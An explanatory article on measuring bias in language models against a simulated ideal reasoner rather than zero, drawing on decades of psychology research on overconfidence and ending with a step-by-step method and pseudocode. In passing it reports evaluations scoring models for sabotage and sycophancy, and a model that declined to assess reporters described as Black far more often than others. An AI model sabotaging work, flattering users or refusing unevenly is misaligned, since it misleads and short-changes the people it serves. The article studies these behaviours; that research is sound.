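# Simulating an Ideal Reasoner Before Calling an AI Model Biased

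## What bias scores measure and what they compare a model with

Researchers test language models for biases much as psychologists test people. They ask the model a set of questions, turn its answers into a score, and compare that score with the one they would expect from an unbiased model. But a model could reason perfectly and still get a different score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reports 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 80 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy. Yet it also reported 80% confidence in the 20 wrong answers, because it had no information that distinguished them from the other 80. An evaluator who looks only at those 20 will correctly find that the model was "confident when wrong", but this does not by itself show overconfidence.

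The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, makes the same point about people taking a quiz. When their guesses are sorted by outcome, even perfectly rational people will look too sure of the wrong ones and not sure enough of the right ones. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report a figure sorted this way for AI agents, which estimated the chance that a coding agent built on the same model would complete a software task. On the tasks that failed, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher. For a calibrated agent, that figure could have been as high as 17%. About 28% of the tasks succeeded, so it could have given such high estimates to at most 40 tasks in 100, and at most 12 of those would be among the 72 failures. The 62% is still far too high, but it should be compared with a figure of up to 17% rather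 than with zero. The study also reports a result that isn't sorted by outcome. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing finished work, predicted 73% success on average, while the true rate was 35%.

### Scores and their reference points

An evaluation is a set of prompts, a procedure for collecting a model's responses, and a rule for turning them into a score. For example, Anthropic ran 16 models through generated scenarios for four behaviors, including sabotage and a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The score was the share of runs rated at least 7 out of 10 for presence of the behavior, and lower was better.

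A bias score is a score whose size evaluators treat as the amount of bias. Its reference point is the value at which they would report no bias, and they often don't state it. For Anthropic's sabotage score, the reference point is zero, which seems uncontroversial.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures a model's "overconfidence rate", the share of its strongly worded answers that are wrong. Zero is harder to defend as the ideal score here, because a speaker could be sure of reaching it only by keeping strong wording for complete certainty. GPT-4o scored about 15%, Llama 70B 39% and Llama 8B 49%. Someone who said "I'm confident" whenever they were 85% sure, and was right 85% of those times, would also score 15%. The same defense doesn't work for the Llama models, since hardly anyone uses strong wording when they expect to be wrong 39% or 49% of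 the time. The Llama models were also not significantly more accurate when they worded an answer strongly, which is arguably more damaging because a reader could learn next to nothing from the wording.

When models state their confidence as a number, evaluators usually compare it with the diagonal of a calibration plot. They group answers by stated confidence, plot the share of correct answers in each group, and draw the line where the two are equal. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this for 11 models on six question sets. On average the models reported 88% confidence and got 79% right, so their overconfidence, which the study measures as mean confidence minus accuracy, was 9 percentage points.

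Tests of risk attitude use amounts of money. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures a model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the model finds exactly as good as a given gamble, and compares it with the gamble's expected value, the average payoff over many plays. A gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of $50. A model that would accept a sure $30 instead of this gamble counts as risk-averse, and one that would turn down a sure $60 counts as risk-seeking.

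### Two meanings of bias

In one sense, bias is a departure from a norm of good reasoning. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) uses the term for systematic deviations from normative forms of processing. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this sense to language models, defining a bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer on tasks where that answer can be computed.

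Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, count errors as bias only if they are systematic. The reasoner must be wrong on average across a wide range of situations, and worse off as a result. Their example is people who give too little weight to how common a disease is, and so jump to conclusions when a test for a rare disease comes back positive but are too hesitant when the disease is common. A researcher who studied only rare diseases would report one bias, a researcher who studied only common ones would report its opposite, and neither would see that the same habit causes both.

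The other sense of bias is sensitivity to something that should be irrelevant, and it requires no correct answer. The evaluator writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in a feature that ought to make no difference, and looks for a change in the response. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of whether longer reasoning reduces bias, works this way throughout. Seven models chose options on a numbered scale in 30 decision scenarios. Each scenario had a control version and a version with a manipulation, such as an arbitrary number that might pull an estimate toward it (an anchor). The score is

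s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the model's average option number with and without the manipulation, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, so that a positive s always means movement in the direction the bias takes in people. A model that averages option 5 of 11 without the anchor and option 7 with it scores 0.2, taking k as +1. Only anchoring moved the models in the human direction. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in all seven models, and in this sense of the word that is bias too, because the answer still depends on something that shouldn't matter.

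A score of zero on this measure means that the feature made no difference. As Kraishan points out, it does not measure whether either answer was good. A model that picked option 6 for every question would score zero but do terribly against any norm of good reasoning.

The evaluator can also err in the other direction, by treating a relevant feature as irrelevant. An anchor picked at random is surely irrelevant, but a user's opinion in a sycophancy test often does matter. If users are right more often than chance, a good reasoner who is unsure should move some way toward the user's opinion. An evaluator who sets the reference point at zero in such a test is in effect comparing the model with a reasoner who ignores evidence.

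### Bayes' rule, calibration and expected utility

To work out what a good reasoner would answer, an evaluator needs some standard machinery. The rule for changing beliefs in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is its earlier probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994) gives an example in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*. About 2% of adults have schizophrenia, and a screening test detects 95% of cases and gives a negative result for 97% of people without it. Of 1,000 adults, 19 of the 20 with the illness will test positive, but so will about 29 of the 980 without it, so a positive result means only a 39% chance of illness. Hahn and Harris defend the rule as a norm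 on grounds of accuracy, citing a proof that other ways of updating need more evidence, on average, to become equally accurate.

Calibration is the match between confidence and results. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Dorst distinguishes two terms that people usually treat as synonyms. People are over-calibrated if they are right less often than their confidence implies, and overconfident if they are more confident than their evidence warrants. An answer key is enough to check for over-calibration but not for overconfidence.

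Expected utility is the corresponding standard for choices. The agent multiplies the value it places on each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. That value need not be proportional to money. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes AIs that value each extra dollar less than the last and would therefore take $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. If the utility of a sum is its square root, the sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so the agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble is $25. This agent is strongly risk-averse when measured against the gamble's expected value of $50, but it has made no mistake given what it values. Forethought would like developers to train AIs to have such preferences deliberately.

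### Why "no bias" need not mean a score of zero

A null hypothesis is the claim that a researcher uses a statistical test to challenge, typically that the effect under study is absent. The researcher works out what the data would look like if the claim were true, then checks whether the real data differ too much from that. Cohen notes that a null hypothesis can just as well specify a nonzero value, such as a difference of 4 or a correlation of .20. He calls the zero case the "nil hypothesis" and complains that researchers use it almost universally.

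(Cohen's screening example carries a second warning. A healthy person has only a 3% chance of testing positive, yet about 61% of the people who test positive are healthy. In the same way, a score that an unbiased model would rarely produce does not yet make it probable that the model is biased. That depends also on how common the bias was to begin with.)

The choice of null hypothesis can matter a lot when measuring position bias, a preference for whichever option comes first. Even a model without this bias would pick the first option some of the time when answering multiple-choice opinion questions. Huang and colleagues put this chance rate at 36.8% and found that their three models picked the first option about 78% of the time, an excess of 41 points. But they also compute a "position independence" score, 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of first choices, and this score is highest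 when p is one half. A model that picked the first option exactly at the chance rate would therefore score 0.74, while one that favored the first option enough to pick it half the time would get a perfect 1.

The correction is sometimes too small to matter. Kraishan reports the absolute value of s as well as s itself, and random variation alone will make the absolute value greater than zero. If a model's answers on an 11-point scale vary by about one option from run to run, ten runs of each version would give an average absolute value of about 0.04 even without bias. The averages for the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models were between 0.24 and 0.30.

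Research on human optimism encountered a less obvious version of the problem. Psychologists ask people whether they are more or less likely than the average person to get some disease, often on a scale from −3 to +3. They read a negative group average as optimism, since a whole group can't be below its own average. Suppose the disease strikes 10% of people. One person in ten has a family history and a risk of 55%, the other nine have a risk of 5%, and everyone knows their own risk exactly. The nine tick −1, and the tenth ticks +3, the highest option. The group average is −0.6, so the group looks optimistic although nobody holds a false belief. Hahn and Harris describe their earlier demonstration that perfectly Bayesian agents would appear optimistic on the standard questionnaires, partly for this reason. The effect grows when small samples miss the rare high-risk people, and when people's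 estimates of how common the disease is contain random error.

Dorst concludes that calibration is the wrong null hypothesis for tests of overconfidence. The alternative is to give the same test to an ideal reasoner, a simulated agent that updates its beliefs by probability theory and picks the best option for a stated goal, using only the information the tested model had. This agent is the null model, which describes how scores would come out without the alleged bias. Its average score over repeated simulations, together with the range of those scores, is the null score. Any part of a measured bias that the test's design would produce even in this agent is an artifact, and the observed score minus the null score is the excess over the null.

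Artifacts have four main sources:

- Evaluators may select items after they know the outcome, as they do when they look at confidence in the wrong answers alone.
- They may have information that the model lacks: when Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and a minimum age, even the best possible guesses would have fallen within the allowed margin only 57% of the time.
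- The scoring rule may reward the very behavior under test, and Dorst mentions the case of people who give a range for an unknown quantity, who will widen it if researchers pay for accuracy and shrink it if they pay too much for narrowness.
- Random error can create a pattern with no lean behind it, since confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, which Michael and colleagues consider the simplest explanation of that pattern in people.

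## How research on human overconfidence came to simulate rational people

The idea of simulating an ideal reasoner came out of a long dispute among psychologists about whether people are overconfident. Most of the evidence came from quizzes with two-choice questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. Participants choose an answer and say how confident they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Researchers compare participants' average confidence with their hit rate, the share of their answers that are correct.

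On many quizzes, average confidence was well above the hit rate. Psychologists called this gap overconfidence, although in Dorst's terms they had observed over-calibration. They explained it by flaws in thinking. For example, people might search their memory mainly for evidence that supports their first guess, or they might flatter themselves. By the 1990s introductory textbooks presented overconfidence as an established fact, which Juslin, Winman and Olsson complained about in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000).

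### The hard-easy effect

The size and even the direction of the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy depend on how hard the questions are. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and many took it as a sign that people don't adjust their confidence enough for how hard a task is.

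In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues instead attributed the gap to quiz writers choosing unusual questions. For example, people who judge a city's size by its fame will usually be right, but they will probably think Seattle is larger than San Jose, when it is smaller. A quiz writer who likes surprising facts will include too many such questions, making people whose confidence suits ordinary questions look overconfident. When researchers picked questions at random from a defined set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the gap nearly disappeared.

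Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the random questions were easier. Gigerenzer's participants got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge ones, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the difference. Several studies, including *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996), then gave people difficult questions and found overconfidence again.

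Juslin and colleagues tried to settle the matter by reviewing the two-choice studies available to them. In 35 samples, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined set. In the other 95, they had chosen questions in some other way or hadn't explained how. Average confidence was 73% for both types, but people answered 72% of the random questions correctly and 64% of the others. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore 1 point for random questions and 9 points for the rest. Difficulty could not explain all of this difference. Among hard samples in which people answered 65% of questions correctly, the gap was 5 points for random questions and 10 points for the rest. That supports Gigerenzer, but the choice of questions doesn't explain the 5-point gap that remained on random questions.

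### Random error in the answers

Another objection to the standard view was statistical. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, noted that researchers usually found too little confidence in experiments on how people revise their opinions, but too much in quizzes. The researchers had sorted their data differently in the two cases. In the opinion experiments, they took all the judgments for which the true probability was, say, 90% and looked at the probabilities people had stated, while in the quizzes they took all the answers given with 90% confidence and looked at how many were right. Perfectly calibrated judgments can produce both patterns at once if people report them with random error.

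Suppose a quiz has 300 questions, and the participant's evidence warrants 60% confidence on 100 of them, 75% on another 100 and 90% on the rest. The participant reports the warranted figure half of the time, 15 points too much a quarter of the time and 15 points too little a quarter of the time, but never goes below 50% or above 100%. They will then report 90% on 75 questions, of which 50 warrant it and 25 warrant only 75%. They will get 85% of these 75 right, so they look overconfident. But on the 100 questions that do warrant 90%, their average report will be just under 89%, which makes them look underconfident.

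Someone who should say 100%, the top of the scale, can only err downward, and someone who should say 50%, the bottom, can only err upward. Reports will therefore be too low on average on very easy quizzes and too high on very hard ones, which is the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of the random error from almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. They calculated that it would put average confidence about 6 points above the hit rate on a quiz with a hit rate of 50%, and the same amount below it on a quiz that everyone answers perfectly.

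They also described an artifact that can appear even when people's reports contain no error. The gap is confidence minus the hit rate, so a researcher who plots the gap against the hit rate uses the hit rate twice. Imagine four groups of people who all report 75% confidence and would all get 75% right in the long run. On a short quiz, two groups happen to get 80% right and two get 70%. The lucky groups look underconfident on an "easy" quiz, and the unlucky ones look overconfident on a "hard" quiz. A researcher can prevent this by splitting the questions into two parts and using one to measure difficulty and the other to measure the gap.

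Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 random samples of questions from their laboratory. Before the corrections, the gap grew by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in the hit rate. Afterwards it grew by only 2 points. That slope was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the data were also compatible with a slope as steep as 4.7 points. They also warn that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined. It seems that artifacts could explain most of the hard-easy effect in these data, but this isn't certain.

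In their view, evidence of a real bias would be overconfidence on quizzes where people answer more than 75% of the questions correctly, because the artifacts produce underconfidence there. They found no study with randomly selected questions that showed this. They limited their conclusion to two-choice general knowledge questions. People show more overconfidence when they give ranges for unknown quantities, and random error explained most but not all of the difference.

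Lyle Brenner, one of the psychologists who wrote the 1996 paper, published a critique of Erev and colleagues in 2000, asking whether researchers should dismiss observed overconfidence as a statistical artifact. Dorst cites Brenner when he concedes that people whose confidence contains random error are only approximately rational. Carelessly reporting a warranted level of confidence is not a failure of reasoning, but letting confidence itself stray from the evidence is, even if the mistakes cancel out over a long quiz. Dorst notes that statistical tests by David Budescu and colleagues suggest that careless reporting cannot account for the gap, but those tests did not examine whether confidence itself strays from the evidence.

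### Why most people can rationally rank themselves above average

Researchers had also inferred overconfidence from the finding that most people consider themselves better than average at everyday skills such as driving and getting along with others. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) call an unjustified belief that you are better than others overplacement. They distinguish it from overestimation, which is thinking that you did better than you did, and overprecision, which is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. These don't always go together, since people tend to underestimate their scores but overplace themselves on easy tests, and do the reverse on hard ones.

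Moore and Healy explain this with a Bayesian model of people who know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and afterwards feels that she scored 8. Her feeling could be wrong, so her best estimate of her score is between 5 and 8. Her estimate of other students' scores should be closer to 5, because she should also allow for the chance that she was unusually good. If quiz difficulty, student skill and the error in such feelings all vary by the same amount, her best estimates are 7 for herself and 6 for the others. If all the students reason this way, and all scored 8 and felt that they had, they will all underestimate their own scores and still believe that they did better than average.

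Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, went further and argued that better-than-average data alone can never show overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, illustrated the point with imaginary drivers. One third are highly skilled and never have accidents, one third have medium skill and a 40% chance of an accident in a given period, and one third have low skill and an 80% chance. At first, no driver knows their own type. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of them should assign a probability of 5/9, or about 56%, to being highly skilled. So most drivers rationally believe that they are probably in the top third, not just above average.

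Only so many people can rationally hold such a belief. Suppose a share x of the population think they have at least a probability q of being in the top share y. If they are rational, at least q × x of the population should be in that top share, so q × x can't be larger than y. The drivers are at the limit, since 5/9 × 0.6 is one third. But people who call themselves better than average may think this is only slightly more likely than not, and in that case almost everyone could rationally say it.

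A bolder claim can reveal overplacement. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 82.5% of American participants put themselves in the top 30% of drivers. If they meant that they each had at least a 50% chance of being there, then at least 41% of all participants should have been in the top 30%, which is impossible. But nobody knows whether they meant that.

Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True overconfidence*, avoided this ambiguity by asking participants how likely they were to be at each position in the population. If everyone is rational, the probabilities people give for being in the top third must average one third. In the driving example, 60% of drivers give themselves a 5/9 chance and the 40% who had an accident know they have no chance, which averages to one third. Merkle and Weber found that participants' beliefs were inconsistent with rational information processing, both in the aggregate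 and individually, and concluded that a psychological bias was the cause.

### When over-calibration is evidence of overconfidence

By this time researchers had several models in which rational or nearly rational people look overconfident. Each model depends on a particular way of forming beliefs, and some also assume that people's starting beliefs match the frequencies on the test. Dorst thinks the researchers' point is more general than they realized. He asks when a gap between confidence and accuracy is evidence about people's rationality, no matter how they form their beliefs.

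Take all the answers in which a quiz-taker, whom Dorst calls Calvin, has 80% confidence. Dorst writes C for Calvin's average confidence in these answers (here 80%), T for the share of them that are true, and R for the average confidence that Calvin's evidence warrants. Calvin is over-calibrated if T is lower than C, and overconfident if R is lower than C. A researcher can observe C and T but not R, so the test works only if T is a good guide to R. Dorst shows that it is a good guide when two conditions hold:

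- **Deference:** on the assumption that the average warranted confidence in these answers is x, the researcher should have confidence x in each of them. In symbols, P(gᵢ | R = x) = x, where gᵢ is the claim that answer i is right.
- **Independence:** on the same assumption, learning that some of the answers are right or wrong should not change the researcher's confidence in the others.

If both hold, the researcher can treat Calvin's answers like tosses of coins whose average probability of landing heads is R. Over many tosses, the share of heads will probably be close to R. A low T then makes a low R more likely, so over-calibration is evidence of overconfidence.

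Deference fails when the researcher knows something relevant that the quiz-taker didn't. In one of Dorst's examples, Georgie gets most geography questions wrong because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. A researcher who knows about the textbook should expect her answers to be right less often than her evidence suggests, and should not call her irrational because of that gap.

Dorst uses an urn of misprinted coins to show how Independence can fail. Sixty coins have heads on both sides and forty have tails on both sides. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. A rational forecaster will be 60% confident that any given toss will land heads. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so the forecaster will be right either every time or never, and can't be calibrated. Deference still holds, because the researcher knows nothing that the forecaster doesn't. Independence fails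 because all ten outcomes depend on which coin is drawn.

To show how much a test result should change a researcher's mind, Dorst supposes that Calvin has given 50 answers with 80% confidence. The researcher starts out thinking that R is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%, and will call Calvin substantially overconfident if R is below 75%. That is true of 15 of the 40 possible values, so the initial probability of substantial overconfidence is 37.5%. The researcher then learns that 35 of the 50 answers, or 70%, are true. If R equals t, the probability of this result is proportional to

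t³⁵ × (1 − t)¹⁵

which is highest when t is 70%. Bayes' rule therefore shifts probability toward values near 70%, and the probability of substantial overconfidence rises to 78%.

Suppose the researcher also knows that the test was tricky, so that each answer was 10 points less likely to be true than Calvin's evidence suggested. The calculation is the same, with t − 0.10 in place of t. The researcher would now expect a score of 70% if Calvin's 80% confidence were exactly right, so that score now counts in his favor instead of against him. The probability of substantial overconfidence falls from 37.5% to 22%, and the probability that R is between 75% and 85% rises from 27.5% to 61%.

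According to Dorst, researchers almost always have information of this kind, because they know the hit rate once they have marked the quiz. On a two-choice question, an overconfident person will usually pick the same answer as a rational one but be too sure of it, so a low hit rate isn't by itself a sign of overconfidence. But it does mean that a researcher should expect a smaller share of Calvin's answers to be true, even if he is rational. If every answer is wrong, for example, none of his 80% answers can be right, no matter how well he reasoned.

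Philosophers could dispute Deference. If the same evidence can justify more than one level of confidence, a researcher might reasonably be more cautious than a rational Calvin. And if rational people can be unsure how much confidence their evidence warrants, Deference will sometimes fail. Dorst leaves open whether people who hold either view can justify calibration tests, although he knows of one weaker principle that might save a version of the argument on the second view.

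### The simulated coin reader

Since we should expect some over-calibration from rational people, Dorst needed to know how much. He simulated a woman called Bianca, who can read markings on coins that show each coin's probability of landing heads. The coins stand for quiz questions, and the probabilities for the confidence that the evidence warrants. In each trial he drew a set of coins at random, with probabilities between 50% and 100%. Bianca guessed heads for each coin and gave its true probability as her confidence. He repeated this many thousands of times and compared trials with different hit rates.

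Bianca was perfectly calibrated across all trials. On trials with a hit rate of 75%, her average confidence was 75%. But on trials with a hit rate of 60% it was 72.7%, and on trials with a hit rate of 90% it was 77%. She was over-calibrated on the hard trials and under-calibrated on the easy ones, so this ideal reasoner shows the hard-easy effect without making any mistake.

It happens because a trial can go badly for two reasons. The set may contain many coins with a low probability of heads, or the coins may land tails more often than their probabilities suggest. Bianca can read the markings and lower her confidence when the coins are poor, but she can't foresee bad luck, which affects the hit rate much more. If the coins' probabilities come in steps of 10 points, the choice of coins accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the hit rate, so her average confidence moves only about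 16% as far from 75% as the hit rate does.

On a quiz with a 60% hit rate, then, the simulated rational people have a gap of 12.7 points between confidence and accuracy, even though their gap is zero over all quizzes together. If real people had a gap of 20 points on such a quiz, they would exceed the rational gap by about 7 points.

Dorst also simulated a noisy ideal reasoner, a version of Bianca whose confidence varies randomly around each coin's probability. Her calibration curve is too flat even over all trials, because errors near the ends of the scale can go only one way. This resembles the model of Erev and colleagues, but Dorst treats the error as a gap between people's confidence and what their evidence warrants, rather than between their confidence and what they privately believe.

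### What the simulations explained about real people

Dorst then tried the method on an experiment of his own. He recruited 200 US residents online and showed each 20 random pairs from the 20 most populous American cities. For each pair, they chose the city they thought was larger and gave their confidence. On average they were 79.8% confident and got 68.0% right. When he separated the questions by difficulty, he found a large hard-easy effect. On hard questions, where fewer than 75% of answers were correct, people were 75.1% confident but only 45.2% correct. On easy questions they were 84.7% confident and 92.1% correct. Accuracy on the hard questions was worse than chance, so at least some of those pairs must have misled people.

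To compare these people with Bianca, the ideal reasoner, Dorst discarded simulated trials until the hit rates were as close as possible to the real ones. Bianca's curves were far from perfect calibration, but they were steeper than the human ones, which means that higher confidence was a better sign of accuracy for her than for the participants. If the simulation is a good model of the test, the participants were well short of perfectly rational, though not by as much as a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

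The noisy ideal reasoner matched the human curves more closely, but only when its errors were very large. Their standard deviation was 0.3, or 30 percentage points on a scale only 50 points long. This was the largest value Dorst allowed in his pre-registration, the analysis plan he filed before the experiment, so an even larger one might have fitted better. People with errors this large may have the right level of confidence on average, but their confidence in a particular answer will often be far off.

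Neither simulation readily produced a quiz as hard as the real one. Of 8 million trials with the noisy reasoner, only 183 had a hit rate of 51.5% or less, while the real hit rate on hard questions was 45.2%. Such low hit rates are very rare if answers are independent of each other, but the answers on this quiz probably weren't. Someone who has the wrong idea about one American city is more likely to be wrong about others.

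Dorst therefore tried a model in which the evidence itself can be misleading. In each trial he made all the coins land heads more or less often than their markings indicated, by a random amount that averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 20 points. Very low hit rates became much easier to find, and the curves fitted the human data well with only half as much random error in Bianca's confidence. On this account, the participants were roughly rational but had misleading evidence about city sizes. However, Dorst realized that the model suited his experiment only after seeing the results, so he had not pre-registered the comparison, and he warns readers not to rely on it too heavily.

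A researcher who can assume any amount of misleading evidence can explain almost any gap on a single quiz, so many quizzes on different subjects would be a better test. If the evidence is misleading at random, people should be overconfident about some subjects and underconfident about others, and the errors should roughly cancel out. Juslin and colleagues found an average gap of 1 point over 35 random samples, which fits this prediction. The 12-point gap on Dorst's quiz is weak evidence either way, because it comes from one subject.

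Dorst suggests that his argument might also cover tests in which people give ranges. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Amazon, the true value is outside it as much as half of the time. Such a range amounts to two claims, each made with 95% confidence, that the quantity is above the lower limit and that it is below the upper limit. In his simulations of hard tests, at most 75% of claims made with 95% confidence were true. If a quarter of the true values are below people's ranges and another quarter above, half of the ranges will miss. So rational people could miss that often on a hard test, although this doesn't show that the people in those studies were rational.

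### Overplacement that a rational population could not produce

Benoît, Dubra and Moore also compared people with rational agents, but used proofs to work out what a rational population could do. In their first experiment, 129 people saw sample questions for an easy quiz on math and logic. Before taking the quiz, they could try to win $10 by betting either on how they would rank or on a random draw with known odds. When the choice was between ranking in the top half and a draw with a 50% chance of winning, 74% bet on themselves. That share is within the limit for a rational population, even though it looks like overconfidence.

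The results of two harder choices were also within the limits for rational people. When the alternative was a draw with a 50% chance of winning, 52% of people bet on ranking in the top 30%, and up to 60% could have done so rationally. When the draw had a 60% chance of winning, 64% bet on ranking in the top half, and up to 83% could have done so rationally. *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008), an early version of the paper, reported that this experiment gave no evidence of overconfidence.

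Benoît and colleagues changed their conclusion after checking the bets against people's actual ranks. If rational people prefer a bet on ranking in the top 30% to a draw with a 50% chance of winning, at least half of them should succeed. In 2013, they reported that only 32.8% did, and that the probability of such a low figure in a rational population was less than 1%. Among people who preferred a bet on ranking in the top half to a 60% draw, at least 60% should have succeeded and 54.9% did, but chance could easily explain that shortfall. The earlier test had missed the overplacement because it considered only how many people bet on themselves, not how many of them succeeded.

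In the second experiment, 74 students stated the probability that they would rank in the top half, under a payment rule that made honest answers the most profitable. In a rational population these probabilities would average 50%, or at most 52% because the students could only give even numbers. The actual average was 67.2%. The excess came from students with middling scores on a five-question practice quiz, who expected to do about as well as the best ones. Students who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them succeeded. Those who got four right gave themselves 69%, but only 41% succeeded, and those who got three right gave themselves 68%, but only 36% succeeded.

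These results still depend on assumptions about what the participants knew and wanted. If the quiz was easier than they expected, Moore and Healy's model predicts that even rational people would overplace themselves. Participants may also have enjoyed betting on themselves, and overstating their chances by 30 percentage points would have cost them only about $3 on average in the first experiment and less than 54 cents in the second. In the version published two years later, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) therefore claim only that the data could not have come from rational people who cared about nothing but money. They cite two other well-designed tests that found overplacement, including Merkle and Weber's, and two that did not, including one by Moore and Healy.

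## How to build and run the simulated ideal reasoner

Dorst could simulate an ideal coin reader because he had invented the test and knew each coin's true probability of landing heads. Evaluators of language models can simulate an ideal reasoner too if they can write down the process that generates their questions and what a model could have known when it answered. A good example is the Bayesian Assistant from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well models learn a traveler's tastes.

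In each of five rounds, a simulated traveler looks at three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one of them and is then told which one the traveler wanted. The traveler gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the case where all four weights are zero leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travelers. The Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all of them as equally likely. After each round it rules out those who would have chosen differently, and it bases its next recommendation on the average weights of those who remain.

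The Bayesian Assistant picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% of the time after five. Guessing would give 33%. Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models tested, reached 58% after five rounds, and human participants reached 47%. Llama was 42 percentage points short of a perfect score. The Bayesian Assistant was also 19 points short, because five choices don't reveal everything about a traveler, so only the other 23 points of Llama's shortfall need to be explained by something Llama did.

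### The seven steps

1. Model how the items and their true answers arise. The evaluator can reuse the real test items or generate new ones, and must decide whether the answers depend on each other and whether simulated users make mistakes. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that travelers never do, so a single slip makes it rule out the right traveler for good. When Qiu and colleagues made travelers choose against their own tastes 10% to 60% of the time, a small model trained to imitate the assistant did better than the assistant itself. If a model can beat the "ideal", the evaluator has probably described the world wrongly.

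2. Fix what the agent knows. This should be everything in the prompt, plus whatever background knowledge the tested model can fairly be expected to have. In one task in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models had to work out which of four types a user belonged to from the user's movie ratings. The models saw each type's average rating for every movie, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings. Samanta and colleagues therefore call it an upper bound and expect some gap. An evaluator who forgets this will mistake missing information for bad reasoning.

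3. Fix the agent's goal and the scoring rule it was told. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a traveler slightly prefers flight A and a 40% chance that they strongly prefer flight B. An agent that wants to match the traveler's choice should recommend A, while one that wants to make the traveler as happy as possible on average should recommend B. Qiu and colleagues scored matches, but their assistant chooses in the second way, so 81% may not be quite the best possible score. It also matters whether the model knew the rule. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, asked models how reliable a stranger's reports were. GPT-5.6 Luna's average answer was 81%, but when the prompt announced that its answers would be scored for accuracy, it nearly always said 50%.

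4. Derive the agent's best response. Sometimes a formula gives it, and sometimes a computer can check every possibility, as with the 624 travelers. In harder cases the evaluator has to approximate. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, wanted the best way to search for a faulty button among four when some buttons were blocked at random and the game could end at any time. They trained a separate program by trial and error and called it near-optimal. Evaluators who skip this step and rely on intuition tend to write down zero or the middle of the scale.

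5. Pass the agent's answers through the same item filters, answer parser and metric as the real model's. If the evaluator drops questions that the model refused to answer, the simulation should drop them too. Arnold and colleagues show how much a filter can matter. When Luna did assess a reporter, it trusted those described as Black slightly more than those described as white (85% against 81%). But it declined to assess 46% of the former and 9% of the latter, giving their reports no weight. With those sessions included, average trust was 69% and 78%, so the filter had reversed the result.

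6. Repeat the whole thing thousands of times. A single run shows one score that an ideal reasoner might get, not the average or the range. The evaluator can redraw the items in every run, which suits a claim about tests of this kind, or keep the real items and redraw only what is left to chance, which suits a claim about this particular test.

7. Compare the model's score with the null score. If the real test turned out unusually hard or easy, the evaluator can keep only the runs that resemble it, as Dorst did with hit rates. How large an excess should change a finding is a separate question.

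In pseudocode:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    items, truths = draw_test()
    clues         = what_the_model_saw(items)
    answers       = best_response(clues, goal, scoring_rule)
    kept          = same_filters(same_parser(answers))
    add same_metric(kept, truths) to scores

null_score = average of scores
null_range = middle 95% of scores
excess     = observed_score - null_score
```

### A small example with two conditions

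Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model answers a yes-or-no question differently when the user writes in capital letters. They ask the question 25 times in each style and calculate the share of yes answers for each. They don't know which way a bias would go, so their score is the absolute difference between the two shares.

Now suppose the model has no such bias. Yes and no are equally good answers, and it says yes half of the time in both styles. The simulation is then very short:

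```
repeat 10,000 times:
    a = number of heads in 25 fair coin tosses
    b = number of heads in 25 more
    record |a - b| / 25
```

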